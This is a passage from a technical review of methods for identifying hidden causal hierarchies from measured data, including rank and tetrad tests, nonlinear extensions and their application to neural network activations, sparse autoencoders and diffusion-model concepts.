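- Most directions. The covariances are equally consistent with verbal ability causing general ability, which in turn causes mathematical ability. The test can rule out the case where verbal and mathematical ability both cause general ability, because the verbal and mathematical scores would then be uncorrelated.
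- Hidden variables that only pass on an effect. Without scores 7 and 8, the data would fit a direct link between verbal and mathematical ability equally well.
- The links within a group. If several hidden variables share children, the ranks do not show which of them affects which child.

The theorem also covers only the graph, not each student's values for the hidden variables. On artificial data with 10,000 observations and Gaussian noise, the algorithm found 89% of the groups in trees and 73% in more general graphs. A group counted as wrong if even one variable was misplaced. With 2,000 observations, the algorithm found 79% in trees and 60% in general graphs. The best alternative found 63% and 35% with the larger sample.

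### Nonlinear hierarchies

Covariances capture only linear relationships. *Identification of Nonlinear Latent Hierarchical Models* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) allows general smooth functions. Its method picks one measured variable and trains a generative model with three hidden parts. One part is shared by the chosen variable and the others, one belongs only to the chosen variable, and one belongs only to the others. Whatever the chosen variable shares with the rest comes through its parents, so the shared part recovers those parents. Measured variables with equivalent shared parts have the same parents. The method then treats the recovered parents as measurements and repeats.

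The theorem requires every hidden variable to have two pure children and no sibling to cause another, even indirectly. It then identifies both the graph, including the directions of its links, and the hidden variables up to an invertible transformation. This is much more than the linear theorem provides, but it relies on the strong assumption that every hidden variable and every noise term is a function of the measured variables. The assumption fails if each of m measurements is a single number with its own noise, because the m noise terms and at least one hidden variable make at least m + 1 unknowns, which m numbers cannot determine. It is more plausible if each measurement is a long vector, such as an image.

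*Learning by Analogy* (2025) notes that a hidden variable can also be a vector, and that the transformation may mix its entries. If the dog and labrador weights were the two entries of one hidden variable, the theorem would allow the transformation to replace (z_p, z_c) with (z_p + t z_c, z_c) for any t.

Kong and colleagues tested the method on artificial data and two real data sets. The first real data set came from an online personality test with six questions for each of five traits and about 19,500 answers per question. The method grouped questions about the same trait together but left some questions out. Such answers surely contain noise, so the theorem does not strictly cover them. The second consisted of handwritten digits. The researchers cropped each image twice and rotated each crop twice to get four views, and the method correctly paired the views from the same crop. The variables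 recovered from paired views predicted each other with an R² of 0.65 to 0.78, compared with 0.42 to 0.53 for other pairs. The researchers caution that the search may not suit large data sets.

*Differentiable Causal Discovery for Latent Hierarchical Causal Models* (Prashant, Ng and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the measurements determine everything. It replaces the covariances with derivatives. For two groups of measurements, A and B, it takes the expected value of each measurement in A given those in B, and differentiates it with respect to the measurements in B. If one hidden variable separates the groups, all these expected values depend on a single number computed from B, so their gradients are proportional to one another and the matrix of derivatives has rank 1.

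Their theorem identifies the graph up to the labels of the hidden variables, but not the variables' values. It still requires two pure children for each hidden variable, and a layered graph, in which all the measurements below a hidden variable are the same number of steps from it. It also requires that everything that can be learned about d hidden variables from a group of measurements fits into d numbers. This fails, for example, if the uncertainty about a single hidden variable depends on the measured values, because the estimate and its uncertainty usually take two numbers.

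The method trains a single neural network in which every possible link has a learned on-off switch. On four kinds of small artificial graph, its average F1 for the links was 0.95 to 0.97, compared with 0.61 to 0.79 for the 2023 method. From images of handwritten digits, it learned a graph of 62 hidden variables, with digit identity mostly at the top and local details at the bottom. The loss penalises any hidden variable with fewer than two pure children, so a graph learned from images will tend to satisfy this condition even if the process that generated the images does not.

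Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian Rank Constraint for Learning Structure of Nonlinear Latent Variable Models*, use the log of the probability density of the measurements. They take its second derivatives, each with respect to one variable from group A and one from group B. If d hidden variables Z separate the groups, the matrix of these derivatives is

V_A × Cov(Z given A and B) × V_Bᵀ,

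where V_A and V_B describe how strongly the measurements respond to Z. Each factor has a side of length d, so the rank is at most d, and it equals d unless a factor is degenerate. In the linear Gaussian case this reduces to the tetrad constraints.

The formula requires the derivative of each measurement's log density given Z to be linear in Z. A measurement exp(Z + noise) satisfies this, but Z² + noise does not. If both groups contain one measurement of Z and one of Z², each with Gaussian noise, the matrix has rank 2, implying two hidden variables instead of one. Li and colleagues prove that the error is small if the measurements nearly determine Z or the curvature is low.

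Li and colleagues apply the test to models in which each measured variable has one hidden cause. The first step identifies which measurements share a cause, and the second finds the graph among the hidden causes, up to the same ambiguity about directions as in the linear case. The guarantee for the second step assumes that the first found the right groups. On artificial data with five kinds of nonlinear function, the average F1 was 0.974, compared with 0.442 for the 2024 method. The 2024 method had scored above 0.95 on its own test graphs, so such comparisons depend heavily on which method's assumptions the data fit. They also selected 14 economic time series from four groups, such as interest rates and exchange rates, and recovered factors that corresponded well to the groups.

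### Activation vectors as measurements

The simplest way to apply this to a neural network is to treat each entry of an activation vector as a measurement and the features as hidden causes, but then there are no pure children, because nearly every feature affects nearly every entry. In the running example, an entry is a pure child of the dog weight only if the labrador atom b − ta is zero there, so that b_i = t a_i. The ratio b_i/a_i usually differs from entry to entry, so for any t at most one entry qualifies, and the condition requires two. If several entries responded to the dog direction and not to b, the condition would favour t = 0, as the anchor-word condition does.

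The ranks don't help either. With 768 entries, the matrix of covariances between one half and the other has a rank of at most 384. Thousands of features would bring the rank to this maximum, which would show only that there are at least 384 hidden variables.

The latents of a trained autoencoder look more suitable because each should respond to one feature, but an ideal autoencoder has only one latent per feature, which is too few to separate the feature from the latent's errors. One could still look for causes above the latents, such as "text about farming" above latents for cows, tractors, harvests and barns. If the cause is on or off and the latents are independent given the cause, the tetrad constraints hold exactly, because any function of an on-off variable is linear in that variable.

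The constraints also hold for any four mutually exclusive latents, whether or not they have a common parent. If two latents never fire together, their covariance is minus the product of their average activations, so the three products in the tetrad test are equal. The signs of the covariances rule out a single common cause, because one cause cannot make three latents all negatively correlated with one another. If it pushes the first in the opposite direction to the second and the third, it pushes those two in the same direction.

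A parent latent and its children also fit the theorems poorly. If dog and labrador are both measured, the link between them is a link between measurements, which these theorems exclude. The data for such a test also depend on the shift t. Suppose again that 20% of inputs contain other dogs and 5% contain labradors. The covariance between the dog activation and the unscaled labrador weight is then 0.0375 + 0.0475t, which is positive at t = 0, zero at about t = −0.79 and negative at t = −1. Depending on t, a test on the latents could find a positive link, no link or a negative link in the same activation vectors.

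Similar atoms also make the codes ambiguous. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, considers such similarity likely unavoidable in language models. It describes a remedy in which researchers fine-tune the language model together with the autoencoder and force the atoms to be perpendicular. Like Soni and Haupt's dictionary of perpendicular atoms, this selects t = 0, but it changes the network, so it doesn't show how the original network represented dogs.

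Measurements of the same feature at several layers of a network are causally linked and share errors, because each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before. Measurements from two separately trained networks would come closer to being independent. A hidden variable recovered from both would then be a property of the text, and neither network would need to have a single direction for it.

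### Concepts in image models

*Learning Discrete Concepts in Latent Hierarchical Models* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) develops a theory for concepts with a finite number of values, such as a dog's breed, in data such as images. It replaces the requirement of pure children with the weaker condition that the measured variables affected by one lowest-level concept must not all be affected by another. Under further conditions, each of these concepts can be identified up to the names of its values, and the graph above them can be identified too. However, the theory requires every combination of low-level and high-level values to have positive probability. A labrador that is not a dog has probability zero, so the theorem excludes the strict parent-child relation that defines a hierarchy of features.

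They used the theory to interpret diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many steps. Only the broad content is recoverable at high noise levels, so they associated these levels with high-level concepts and lower levels with details.

Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, applied this idea directly. They trained sparse autoencoders on the internal features of text-to-image diffusion models at several noise levels, then used a standard causal discovery algorithm to link the latents across levels into a graph of concepts. They also used the graph to steer the generated images. Their theorem guarantees that each recovered variable corresponds to one true variable, which would rule out mixtures such as z_p + t z_c. Its key condition is that the graph has few links, but a sparse autoencoder instead limits how many latents are active on an input. The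 theorem also assumes that the variables have smooth probability densities, and a latent that is exactly zero on most inputs does not. The graphs and the steering are therefore evidence that the latents are useful, but not that the theorem applies to them.

The two papers also disagree on the direction of causation, since a high-level concept causes its details in the 2024 model, whereas the details cause the concept in the 2025 model. For example, in the 2025 model, wheels, a frame and handlebars in the right arrangement make a bicycle. This model needs fewer links, because the 2024 model has to add links among the parts to keep the wheels attached to the frame. Kong and colleagues prefer the 2025 model on the principle of *causal minimality*, which holds that the simplest causal model that explains the data is the true one.
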